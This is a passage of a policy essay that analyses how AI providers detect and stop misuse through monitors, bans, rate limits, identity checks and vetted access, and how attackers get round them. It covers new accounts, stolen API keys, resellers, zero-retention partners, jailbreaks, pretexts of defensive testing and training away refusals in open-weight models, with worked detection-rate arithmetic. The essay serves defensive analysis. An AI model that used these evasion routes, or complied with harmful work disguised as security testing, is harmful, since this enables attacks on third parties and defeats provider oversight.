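These calculations assume that a ban ends the project. If the attacker opens a new account, he keeps the answers he already has and continues from there. Over 100 requests with d at 5%, he should expect about five bans, and replacing those accounts at $20 per subscription costs him about $100. In general, detection then costs him n × d × the price of an account, on average.

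Slow review reduces the total fee an attacker pays for accounts, because he needs fewer of them. If he gets an average of 20 requests before a flag and another 20 before the ban, each account lasts for an average of 40 requests, and he needs only two or three accounts.

Identity checks work differently because an attacker might have only a few identities. The table shows his chance of getting all 100 answers if the provider bans each identity after its first flagged request and he switches to the next.

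| Identities available | Chance of getting all 100 answers |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6% |
| 2 | 4% |
| 3 | 12% |
| 5 | 44% |
| 10 | 97% |

Redwood Research's plan considers bioterrorists who work as a small team. They might have several genuine passports between them, and a team of three would finish 12% of the time, about 20 times as often as one person. Temporarily banning an offender's close associates, as the plan suggests, is therefore more useful than it might seem.

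One of Anthropic's biology cases shows how quickly users can return. In May 2026, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application to make the chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. Investigators found that the request came through a platform serving dozens of life scientists in regions where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. They banned all the associated accounts and worked with partners to take down the relays that hid the users' location.

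The classifier had blocked the original requests, but the ban did little to stop the people behind them. The operator was back within days, and within weeks he was using consumer subscriptions under new identities to develop the platform. He also changed it to send biology questions to other companies' more permissive models. Claude wrote much of the code for this change after he presented the task as reducing unnecessary refusals. The chikungunya research continued, and Claude helped edit its written results.

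### Banning companies that copy models

The largest published test of bans comes from distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the answers of a stronger one. Companies often do this with their own models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude without permission. By Anthropic's count, they had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

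Under Greenblatt's formula, a provider that detected only one request in a million would still catch a campaign of 16 million requests more than 99.9% of the time. Anthropic did catch the campaigns, but bans didn't end them. Its September report describes further copying by seven Chinese companies, including all three from February. When Anthropic banned nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another pool of accounts.

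These companies could also learn by trial and error, which Greenblatt expected bans to limit. One company sent Claude more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique for extracting the model's hidden reasoning. Most of the techniques failed, but the company then used the successful ones in a larger campaign.

Anthropic competes with these companies and supports export controls against China, so it has reasons to publicise such accusations. None of the three companies accused in February had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the story. According to Just Security, OpenAI made a similar complaint to a committee of the US House of Representatives, saying that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions.

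A small group planning an attack has far less money than Alibaba but needs far fewer accounts. It could also buy access from the same kinds of resellers, as the biology platform's developers did.

### Linking accounts to one another

A ban lasts only if the provider can recognise a returning user. Shared payment methods, identical patterns of use and coordinated timing helped Anthropic connect DeepSeek's accounts. Moonshot used several types of account, which made its campaign harder to recognise as one operation. Alibaba paid with virtual cards, registered with disposable email addresses and routed its traffic through home internet connections, which left Anthropic fewer ways to link its accounts.

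What users write can also reveal who they are. Three Iranian propaganda operations registered with foreign phone numbers and hid their location, but the operators repeatedly named their institutions and roles in conversations with Claude. A man in Bangladesh rotated through 29 accounts to produce fake political news. His program always asked for 15 headlines, three detailed stories and 15 image descriptions, and Anthropic built detectors for his patterns of behaviour in case he came back.

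Linking also affects how well rate limits work, as the averages from four copying campaigns show.

| Campaign | Exchanges | Accounts | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, at its peak | Nearly 3 million in a day | More than 3,500 | About 860 |
| Zhipu | 770,609 in ten days | 273 | About 280 |
| Xiaomi | More than 400,000 in 20 days | More than 1,500 | About 13 |
| Moonshot | Almost 300,000 in ten days | 5,380 | About 6 |

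Under a limit of 20 requests a day per account, Alibaba would have needed about 150,000 accounts at its peak. Most of Moonshot's accounts would have stayed under the limit if its traffic was spread evenly. The provider would have to apply the limit to the whole group of accounts, which it can do only after linking them.

Anthropic now tries to trace suspicious accounts to an organisation and act against them together, instead of banning them one at a time. This risks linking unrelated people. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed requests meant to copy a model with unrelated customers' requests. Two accounts on such a network may share an address and a payment method but belong to different people.

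Even if a provider is good at recognizing banned users, it may only make it harder for them to return. If it blocks nine out of ten of a banned user's new accounts, the user needs about 50 attempts to get five that work. A person filling in forms might give up before then, but a program can keep opening accounts automatically.

### Identity checks and stolen identities

Anthropic can require users to verify their identity when it detects signs of abuse, such as resale of access or use from an unsupported country. Accounts that fail the check lose access. Checking only suspicious accounts protects most customers' privacy and spares them the burden of showing a passport, but attackers whose accounts look normal never have to identify themselves.

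Criminals already have ways to get past identity checks on other services. GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking group that Anthropic investigated, automated identity verification on marketplaces and financial exchanges and stored the approved accounts for later. It also tricked people into completing genuine checks through a fake website, then took over the approved sessions. An AI provider that relied on the same kind of check could have one person's real passport on file for an account that someone else controls.

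Someone who steals an API key avoids the identity check, because the key's owner has already passed it. The thief doesn't pay for his requests, and they appear under the owner's name. One French-speaking hacktivist ran a month-long campaign against European political parties and media using only stolen keys, switching between them so that his requests blended in with those of the owners. He broke into at least 14 of the 42 organisations he targeted.

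Stolen keys also make monitors that build up a user's history less reliable, because the history mixes the activity of two people. A reseller's account can mix that of many more. Anthropic found one account that passed on requests for more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. One of them drafted an entire grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, in about an hour. Banning that account cuts off all its customers at once, but the provider may not know who they are, and each can go to another reseller.

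Even correctly identifying a user may not lead to an arrest. Two members of a Chinese-speaking espionage group were undergraduates at a university in Hunan, and Anthropic knew one of them was interviewing for a job at a security company. Redwood Research expects the threat of prosecution to deter people, but an American provider can do little to arrange a prosecution in China. Reporting such cases can still help the victims. After the Fable 5 suspension, Anthropic also promised to notify the US government quickly of significant misuse and to share its threat reports with the government before publishing them.

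### Access for vetted users

Some customers need help that a provider can't safely offer to everyone. Anthropic gives partners Mythos 5 for defensive work through a programme called Project Glasswing. Guru and colleagues describe a Cyber Verification Program that covers a wider group, letting security professionals continue with some higher-risk tasks that attackers also carry out. Users who haven't qualified get the ordinary safeguards.

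Vetting some customers can make it easier to monitor the rest. In Greenblatt's example, if 2% of harmless requests look exactly like an attacker's, the detection rate cannot exceed 5%. If verified customers send three quarters of those requests and move to a separate service, the share falls to about 0.5% and the maximum detection rate rises to about 20%.

On the separate service, by contrast, honest customers often ask for the same things an attacker would, so the provider depends more on having chosen them well, and also on their security. GTG-50020 broke into an AI vendor's testing system, stole the vendor's keys to several companies' models, and then attacked about 30 AI companies in four days. It was trying to access an unreleased Claude model. Anthropic says GTG-50020 tried more than a dozen routes and all of them failed. Anthropic also found no copying attempts against the Mythos models.

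When access to the best model is difficult, some attackers use another one. Zhipu, a Chinese AI company, gave up on copying Fable 5's cybersecurity skills after the safeguards spoiled its results. It turned to Claude Opus 4.6 and a model from another American company because its employees thought those models had weaker safeguards. A researcher studying how bird flu adapts to mammals exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, using only smaller models with fewer biological safeguards. Anthropic judged that these models gave him mostly clerical help. Both kept going, but they got less than they wanted from the strongest model, which is a benefit.

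After its biology investigations, Anthropic concluded that trusted user programmes are the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities. The toxin cases support this view, since a classifier cannot reliably detect a scientist's reason for redesigning a molecule. The cases also suggest that vetting will be difficult, because the work belonged to state research programmes and a check only for a real laboratory and a respectable employer might have approved both researchers.

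### When the provider keeps no records

Investigators need records, but customers have good reasons to want them deleted. Anthropic admitted that its 30-day retention rule for Fable 5 was a real drawback for customers. But deleting records after 30 days favours patient attackers. Someone who sends three requests a day needs 34 days for a project that takes 100, so the first records are deleted before the project is finished. A provider that slows users down may therefore need to keep its records longer.

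Some customers have a zero data retention agreement, under which the provider doesn't store their exchanges. The chikungunya platform used a service with such an agreement to hide what its scientists were asking. The classifier could still block requests as they arrived, but reviewers could not read them later. Anthropic learned much about the platform partly because its developers also used Claude through ordinary resellers and fake accounts. After the bans, the scientists continued to reach Claude through partners that kept no data.

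A provider could refuse to offer zero data retention to anyone it hasn't vetted, or require partners to keep the records themselves and search them when asked. Either would make it harder for people misusing the service to hide behind a partner, but the second works only if the partner investigates honestly and quickly.

Keeping records can also expose people who never chose to use the service. Anthropic accuses Moonshot and DeepSeek of secretly forwarding some of their customers' requests to Claude. One Moonshot user uploaded surveillance footage of a particular man, and an engineer revealed passwords from several Chinese companies. Investigators at Anthropic could examine this material only because Anthropic had kept it. They had good reason to look, but neither the customers nor the man in the footage had consented.

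### How providers found these cases

Published cases can show what made a provider notice an attacker and how much the attacker had done by then. The group GTG-1002 got Claude's help by claiming to work for legitimate security firms and presenting the work as defensive testing. Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, and the group tried to break into about 30 organisations, succeeding in a handful of cases. Anthropic attributes the eventual detection to how sustained the attack was, which fits the argument that many requests give a provider many chances to detect an attacker. But the group had already stolen data, and Anthropic believes the group may have handed its continuing access to victims' systems to other teams. Banning the group's Claude accounts would not remove that access.

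| Case | What led to detection | Accounts | Done before the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 espionage | Sustained activity | Not published | About 30 targets, a handful breached |
| Chikungunya platform | A classifier blocked a grant application | Not published | Dozens of scientists had access; the classifier blocked the grant requests |
| Russian propaganda in the Central African Republic | A tip from outside investigators | 1 | Daily content for a radio station |
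| Fake news in Bangladesh | An internal investigation | 29 | At least 1,500 headlines and 300 false stories |
| Copying by DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax | Unusual patterns across many accounts | About 24,000 | More than 16 million exchanges |

The chikungunya case was the only one in which a classifier stopped the requests that led to the investigation. In the others, the users had got a lot of help before they were banned. These operations involved many requests, which gave the service many chances to detect them, so they should be the easiest kind to catch. A late ban can still reduce the total harm from cybercrime and propaganda, but the same delay could be disastrous with a biological weapon.

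Anthropic also warns that the cases in its September report aren't typical misuse, because it chose the most notable and novel ones. Guru and colleagues studied a larger group of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and human investigators found the accounts. The share that scored medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second. This might mean attackers are using AI for more dangerous work, but the researchers acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise. They included only accounts with enough detail to classify.

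GTG-1002 got the highest possible risk score, although dozens of medium-risk users each used about as many attack techniques as its 30. Its software set it apart by combining those techniques into a nearly automatic operation. A reviewer who counted suspicious techniques could easily have put this group in the middle of the queue.

The 832 accounts aren't enough to calculate a detection rate, because nobody knows how many similar accounts Anthropic missed. The radio case is a small piece of evidence about the missed accounts. The Russian operator used Claude every day to write broadcast material, and Anthropic began investigating only after outsiders already studying the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation, told it where to look.

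## Harmful uses that need only a few answers

The case for relying on detection depends on n, the number of harmful requests that a project needs. Greenblatt's example sets n at 100, so a provider that catches only one harmful request in 20 still stops almost everyone. For shorter projects, fix the chance of a catch at P and solve the same formula for the detection rate:

d = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/n)

| Harmful requests needed | Chance of a catch if d is 5% | d needed for a 90% chance | d needed for 99% | d needed for 99.9% |
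|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 0.23% | 0.46% | 0.69% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 2.3% | 4.5% | 6.7% |
| 30 | 79% | 7.4% | 14% | 21% |
| 10 | 40% | 21% | 37% | 50% |
| 3 | 14% | 54% | 78% | 90% |
| 1 | 5% | 90% | 99% | 99.9% |

If a harmful project needs 100 requests, monitors can miss about 95% of harmful requests and still have a 99% chance of catching the project at least once. If it needs only one request, they can miss only 1% for the same chance of a catch. Greenblatt's plan was meant to make such high per-request reliability unnecessary.

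Some published results come close to 99% detection for a single request, but don't reach it. The second monitor in *JailbreaksOverTime* caught 95.9% of harmful jailbreaks, and Anthropic's second set of classifiers blocked over 95% of unfamiliar ones. Either rate would be ample for ten requests if each request were an independent chance of detection. Both figures come from fixed collections of attacks, so a determined attacker would probably evade detection more often.

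Higher detection rates are harder to reach because some honest users send requests that resemble an attacker's. In Greenblatt's example, even a 5% detection rate requires that no more than 2% of harmless requests look exactly like the attacker's. A 37% rate requires that share to be below 0.27%, and a 99% rate requires it to be about 0.1%.

The table also counts a flag on the last request as a catch, although the attacker may already have read the answer. If the provider can act only after answering, one of the earlier requests has to trigger the ban. A project of three requests then needs a detection rate of 90% instead of 78%. For a project of one request, no detection rate is high enough, so the provider has to block the answer.

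### How many answers a weapon needs

Redwood Research's plan assumes that a bioterrorist needs hundreds of answers, but Greenblatt admits that the whole argument might depend on whether 1 to 30 could be enough. He says so few answers could be dangerous if the model produced a really good high-level idea, or if it worked like a much better search engine and directed the attacker to the ideal source online.

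He doubts that either would help much. He doesn't see how a single answer from a model could usefully cover something as broad and difficult as how to build a terrible weapon, so he expects at least a moderate amount of back-and-forth. But he says this probably depends on which steps of the work are hard, and experts disagree about that.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, argues that people overestimate the value of written information. Soviet scientists designed an anthrax weapon in Russia and sent detailed protocols and samples to a factory in Kazakhstan, but the factory took five years to produce the weapon. Its staff could fill the gaps in their knowledge only when the designers came to work beside them, and adapting the process to the site took years of experiments. She attributes these difficulties to tacit knowledge,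 skills that people can't fully put into words and that sometimes only a team as a whole has.

If she is right, a few answers won't be enough to build a weapon, however good they are. This supports Greenblatt's argument less than it might seem to, because skills that nobody can put into words can't be learned from 1,000 answers either. On her account, the practical work is the attacker's main obstacle, whether or not the provider is monitoring.

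Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, think such claims about tacit knowledge create a false sense of security. They discuss a Norwegian ultranationalist who made an explosive through complex chemical syntheses, and argue that models can put into words what makes such projects succeed. Three models from 2024 gave them what they considered accurate guidance on a task relevant to producing dangerous viruses.

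The two sides disagree about whether text can teach the work, which is a different question from how much text an attacker needs. Brent and McKelvey also got their guidance through dialogue. When explaining its early focus on biology, Anthropic worried about a model that acts as a "true assistant" and helps in real time when someone gets stuck in an unfamiliar process, and that kind of help takes many requests.

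*The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) argues that some knowledge can unblock a bottleneck, for instance in obtaining equipment or materials. Someone stuck at only one such point might need only one answer, which fits the shorter estimate better.

The best direct evidence on novices comes from a laboratory trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The trial randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading AI models without safety classifiers. Over eight weeks, they attempted a set of tasks that stand in for making a virus. Participants with AI models sent an average of 23 prompts a day, or roughly 850 each in total. Four of the 77 people with models finished the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet.

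In the summer of 2025, about 850 answers were not enough for most novices, and ten would presumably have helped less. If a project made 850 requests, a provider would need only a 0.54% chance of detecting each one to have a 99% chance of catching the project. Even that could be difficult, since most of the requests would look like a biology student's.

However, the trial doesn't establish that getting more answers helps more. The researchers tested this only on the cell-culture task, where heavier users of the models were not significantly more likely to succeed. That estimate is imprecise, and people who are struggling may ask more questions, which could hide a real benefit. Participants with models started tasks more often, and more of them reached 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. A few early answers may therefore have helped more than the hundreds that followed.

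So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They warn against treating this as a worst-case estimate, and models have improved since. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that evaluations clearly placed its 2025 models below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biology. The company can no longer give that assurance for its current models.

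Written problems may take much less conversation with a model than laboratory work does. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, but models working alone were often even more accurate. If a model does better without a novice steering it, an attacker might be able to plan with a few requests but still need hundreds of answers in the laboratory.

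The number of answers needed also depends on who is asking. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) distinguishes small groups with limited resources that might seek known weapons from better-resourced teams, perhaps backed by experts, that might create new ones. A novice needs guidance through the whole process, while an expert team may lack only one piece of it and can tell a good answer from a bad one. In February, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet help such teams create new weapons, and rated the risk as low but with substantial uncertainty.

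Anthropic's real cases range from the bird flu researcher's weeks of messages to the orthopoxvirus grant application drafted in about an hour, though drafting a grant application is far from making a weapon.

Outsiders probably can't settle the dispute. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that governments and companies keep key evidence about attackers' technical bottlenecks confidential, and that testing is often too dangerous. The public evidence supports Greenblatt's estimate of hundreds of requests for novices doing laboratory work, but not for experts, so a provider shouldn't count on 100 chances to catch an expert.

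### One instruction, thousands of actions

An AI agent can work for hours on one instruction, so a project can take hundreds of hours of work without needing hundreds of instructions. Anthropic estimates that in GTG-1002's espionage operation, people had to intervene at perhaps four to six critical decision points in each hacking campaign. If a provider checked only those interventions and d were 5%, it would have a 19% to 26% chance of catching the campaign.

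Other attackers have since automated more of their work. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage group, GTG-20006, whose AI agents checked whether security products detected its malicious software and kept modifying the software until it was no longer detected. The human operator stepped in mainly to refine these workflows.

But agents also leave a long record of their actions. At the peak of GTG-1002's operation, Claude made thousands of requests. After each action, such as searching a database, the software running an agent normally sends the result back to the hosted model to get the next action, so the provider can inspect every step. If the provider counts actions instead of human instructions, n rises again, and 1,000 actions require a detection rate of only 0.46% per action for a 99% chance of detecting at least one.

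Actions are also harder to disguise than requests. GTG-1002 could present its attack as defensive testing, but the agent still had to collect the passwords and take the data. Anthropic has used its study of 832 banned accounts to update its classifiers and expand its probes to look for high-risk behaviour. The Oxford benchmark also ties detection to what the agent does, with a harm window that opens when the agent first commits to a harmful action.

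The provider's thousand chances to detect an operation aren't independent, because a monitor that mistakes the operation for a legitimate security test may approve every action. If an operation has 20 phases and the monitor judges every action within a phase alike, the provider has only 20 effective chances and needs a detection rate of 21% per phase. A human reviewer would be too slow to stop an operation as fast as GTG-1002, so the monitor must be able to stop the agent automatically.

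Some work happens where the provider can't see it. A user can ask for a complete program and run it on his own computer, so the provider sees only one request and one answer. In biology, an agent can write the plan, but the laboratory work leaves no record with the provider.

### The Las Vegas explosion

According to the Associated Press' *Man who exploded Tesla Cybertruck outside Trump hotel used ChatGPT to plan* (2025), Matthew Livelsberger, a US Army Green Beret, blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas on 1 January 2025. He had asked ChatGPT about targets, ammunition and fireworks beforehand.

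Some of his other questions were more suspicious. Officials said he tried to work out how much explosive he needed to trigger the blast (Reuters, *Las Vegas Cybertruck suspect used ChatGPT to plan blast, police say*, 2025).

He asked these questions over about an hour in the days before the explosion, according to Tom's Hardware. A reviewer who read them the next morning couldn't have withdrawn the answers, and banning him would have achieved little if he had finished asking. A report to the police might have helped, because he had not yet picked up the truck, which he rented the day after asking about explosive materials, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Was AI a catalyst in the Cybertruck explosion?* (2025).

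A provider can't call the police about everyone who asks such questions. Suppose 10,000 people a year ask a similar mix of questions, and one of them is planning an attack. Reporting them all would give the police 9,999 false leads. A provider could report only the most alarming conversations, but a careful attacker would leave out the alarming questions.

It is also unclear how much ChatGPT contributed. Livelsberger had served twice in Afghanistan and could probably have found much of this information with a search engine. Experts who spoke to the Las Vegas Review-Journal disagreed on whether the chatbot's role should cause concern.

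When a project is longer, the user is more likely to write something that reveals its purpose, so ordinary-looking requests are less of a problem for the provider. Anthropic banned a user who described himself as a procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau and was buying restricted goods through other countries. His requests for price quotes, tender documents and suppliers each looked mundane, but he also had Claude write briefings to his director that explicitly described the scheme as a way to evade European trade controls.

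### How many escapes a provider can accept

Livelsberger shot himself just before the Las Vegas explosion, which caused minor injuries to seven people and virtually no damage to the hotel. A provider should try to prevent attacks like this, but it can't promise to stop every one, and how many misses it can accept depends on how much harm each one might do.

For phishing, a 1% escape rate might be tolerable. Suppose criminals attempt 100,000 phishing projects a year, and each one that succeeds causes $1,000 of damage. The damage would total $100 million if every project succeeded, but $1 million if only 1% escaped the provider's detection. That is still bad for the victims, but the provider can study the cases it missed and improve its monitors, and banks can sometimes recover the money.

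Failing to detect even one group building a mass-casualty weapon could lead to catastrophe. If ten groups try to build one and each has a 1% chance of escaping detection, there is about a 10% chance that at least one escapes, and with 200 groups the chance rises to 87%.

To keep the chance of any escape at 1%, the provider has to reduce each group's chance of escaping to about 0.1% if there are ten groups, or 0.005% if there are 200. If each project takes ten requests, the provider has to detect 50% of harmful requests with ten groups and 63% with 200. If each project takes three requests, those rates rise to 90% and 96%. The provider doesn't know how many groups will try, so it can't know which rate it needs.

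Anderljung and Hazell, in *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, write that limiting what a model can do, or who can use it, usually prevents some good uses as well. They call this the "Misuse-Use Tradeoff". Where possible, they prefer to limit harm after the misuse has begun or to punish the people responsible, because those measures affect fewer honest users.

They consider restrictions on capabilities most justified when the potential harm is especially great, when other measures work poorly alone, or when the provider can target the restriction narrowly. A mass-casualty weapon that someone could build with only a few answers from a model clearly meets the first condition. It probably meets the second too, since banning the user would come too late and the threat of prison may not deter someone who expects to die.

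### Protection that doesn't need many requests

In the most dangerous areas, a provider can block answers as well as flag them. Anthropic does this for chemical and biological weapons. It also launched Claude Fable 5 with safeguards that restrict a wide range of biological research with both beneficial and harmful uses.

Blocking can also restore some of the repeated chances for detection that Greenblatt relied on, because an attacker who needs only one answer may have to make many attempts. Suppose classifiers block 95% of his attempts, independently of one another. If nobody acts on the blocks, he will need 20 attempts on average to get his answer. If the provider closes his account after three blocks, he has a 14% chance of getting an answer first. Blocking 99% of attempts would reduce that chance to 3%.

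If he has five accounts, the 14% rises to 54%. If he has bought a reliable jailbreak or perfected one on another model, he may need only one attempt. A universal jailbreak is therefore most dangerous in projects that need few answers. A person would still have to review each account before banning it, as with accounts that collect several flags.

Removing dangerous knowledge from the general model protects against both short and long harmful projects, because a jailbreak can't extract knowledge the model doesn't have. Redwood Research considers this sufficient for biology if the provider doesn't need any model that answers biology questions. It doesn't expect this to work for cybercrime, because the main model will probably have the dangerous skills. A provider also couldn't remove everything Livelsberger asked about without making the model useless for hunters and people planning fireworks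 displays.

Vetted access reduces the number of attackers who can ask the model for help. Suppose ten groups would have tried, each with a 1% chance of escaping detection. If vetting keeps out nine of them, the chance that any group escapes falls from about 10% to 1%. But the group that passes the vetting may well be the one with the most expertise, which needs the fewest answers.

The remaining defences are outside the AI service. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) points out that biological information causes no harm until somebody makes and releases something physical, so other organisations can still intervene. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley recommends stronger export controls, which force a secret programme to combine equipment from different sources, even though the pieces may not work well together. She also wants on-site inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that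 bans such weapons. In past programmes, even the threat of an inspection or a police visit led people to stop work, move equipment or destroy material.

Such practical obstacles can make up for many missed detections. If 200 groups each have a 1% chance of escaping detection by the provider, and these obstacles stop 95% of those that do, the chance that at least one group succeeds falls from 87% to about 10%. A 95% failure rate is plausible for novices. About 95% of participants failed in the eight-week trial by Hong and colleagues, even though the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials. Real attackers could take longer than eight weeks, however.

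These obstacles may not last. *The WMDP Benchmark* warns that laboratory automation and outsourcing could make equipment and materials easier to obtain. The calculation also assumes that groups that evade the monitors are no better at laboratory work than other groups. Experts who need only a few answers are probably better at both evasion and laboratory work, so the real risk from them would be higher.

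## Open-weight models, where no provider can watch

An attacker can download the parameters, or weights, of an open-weight model and run it on his own machines, where Greenblatt's plan doesn't apply. The detection rate d is then zero, so making a million requests is no riskier for him than making one.

### What a download removes

According to a July 2026 analysis by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the developer of a closed model can detect and disrupt misuse, improve the safeguards when someone finds a weakness, control who has access, and withdraw the model. A developer that publishes the weights permanently gives up all of these options. When the US government ordered Anthropic to restrict Claude Fable 5, the company could shut the model off for everyone. A developer that received such an order for an open model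 could stop offering the download, but existing copies would still work.

| Safeguard | On the developer's own service | On a downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|
| Logs | The developer can search them for misuse | The user decides whether to keep any |
| Classifiers | They check each exchange | The user can leave them out |
| Bans and rate limits | They apply to every account | There are no accounts |
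| Fixes and recall | They reach all users at once | Old copies stay as they are |
| Refusal training | The user has to get around it | The user can train it away |
| Gaps in the model's knowledge | They remain | They remain unless the user fills them |

Refusal training is part of the weights, so it survives the download, but it is easy to remove. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) removed it from gpt-oss-120b, an open model from their own company, OpenAI, with further training that rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Afterwards it refused close to 0% of them and kept its scores on general tests. DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open model, occasionally refused AISI's cybersecurity tasks, but the testers only had to retry those tasks a few times, without retraining the model.

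Zhipu, known outside China as Z.ai, took more care with GLM-5.3, which it released in August 2026. According to the journalists Baptista and Chen, it added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and trained the model to reject malicious tasks. But someone who downloads the weights doesn't have to run the screening or monitoring, which leaves only the training. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past the model's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. Kumari (2026) reported in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that they also altered the weights to weaken the model's refusals, and that the altered model could still do most of its normal tasks.

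Fasano and colleagues published their results through Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai. But the security research firm Irregular also found that GLM-5.3 refused none of the firm's offensive tasks, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.

Many people use open models through hosting companies, which run the models on their own servers and sell access. A host can keep logs, run classifiers and ban customers, just as OpenAI can. But a banned attacker can use the same model through another host or run it himself, and he keeps the answers he already has.

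In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe predicts that criminals will set up their own hosts and sell access to open models in a "dark economy" like the existing ones for malware and stolen passwords. Attackers would not have to run a large model themselves, and the hosts would have little reason to report them.

Running an open-weight model privately is also getting easier. In August 2025, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match the best models from a year or less before (listed in its *Open-weight models*).

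### How far behind open models are

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open models were on average four months behind the best closed ones. Epoch used its Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, the researchers took the highest-scoring open model then available, found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better, and counted the days since.

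"Not significantly better" is a generous standard. The researchers resampled the benchmark results many times and counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the older model in at least 5% of the samples. When they required the open model to have the higher score, the average gap grew to six months. On a typical day the open model was 8 points behind (90% confidence interval: 7 to 11), about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

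Epoch AI gives two reasons why the true gap may be larger. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, perhaps because their developers optimize more directly for the public tests. Developers of closed models also keep some of their best models unreleased, so the comparison leaves those models out.

AISI measured cybersecurity separately. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro was about five months behind. AISI also used simulated networks in which a model has to carry out a long attack by itself. On one of these, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older.

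AISI summarises these results as a gap of 4 to 7 months, but that range fits GLM-5.2 better than DeepSeek V4-Pro. On the 32-step attack, DeepSeek's model did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the best models for cyberattacks even when it was new. AISI gives less weight to the simulated networks because it has only a few of them.

CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also tested GLM-5.2. It found the model's overall abilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, and its cyber abilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026.

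GLM-5.3 has since replaced GLM-5.2 as the strongest open model for cyberattacks. The Straits Times reported that the US estimate put it about four months behind the leading American systems. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported a larger gap, using Epoch AI's separate cybersecurity index.

| Date of the estimate | Open model | Ability | Months behind |
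|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | The best available on each day | Overall | 4, or 6 by the stricter rule |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Overall | 6 |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Short cyber tasks | 4 |
| July 2026 | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short cyber tasks | 5 |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Long simulated attacks | Almost 7 |
| July 2026 | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Long simulated attacks | More than 7 |
| September 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | About 4 |
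| October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6 to 7 |

These estimates don't show clearly whether open models are catching up. AISI's estimate of the cyber gap narrowed, having been 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. But Epoch AI's estimate of the overall gap widened slightly from its average of three months between January 2023 and October 2025. A difference of two or three months could easily come from the choice of tests.

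A gap in months is also a poor measure of how much more an attacker could do with the closed model. The evaluation company Vals had models try to break into two simulated company networks. DeepSeek's model completed 73% of the objectives, compared with 81% for an OpenAI model available only to approved users, according to Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, a Romanian report on a WIRED article. On the harder network, which led from one company into another, DeepSeek's model completed 21 of 31 objectives and OpenAI's completed 27. The difference was much greater in Irregular's tests, where GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 attack scenarios at least once and GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 10 in a separate test that was not identical. Open models seem to be close to closed ones on moderately difficult attacks and well behind on the hardest.

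A lower price can make up for some of this. On AISI's simulated networks, a long run cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so an attacker could pay for about 71 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Claude. A hosted service would have 71 chances to notice him if those attempts failed, but no provider can see attempts he runs on his own machine.

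### What a few months are worth

Monitoring a closed model can only deny attackers help that they can't get from an open-weight model. If an attacker would succeed 10% of the time with the closed model and 8% of the time with an open one, perfect monitoring prevents two successes in every 100 attempts. The benefit for any particular ability disappears once an open model matches the closed one at it.

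Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, concluded that arguing about access to Anthropic's Mythos models had little point. The cybersecurity agencies of the "Five Eyes" intelligence alliance had just warned about AI-assisted attacks, and he took this to mean they no longer believed anyone could keep powerful hacking abilities from malicious users.

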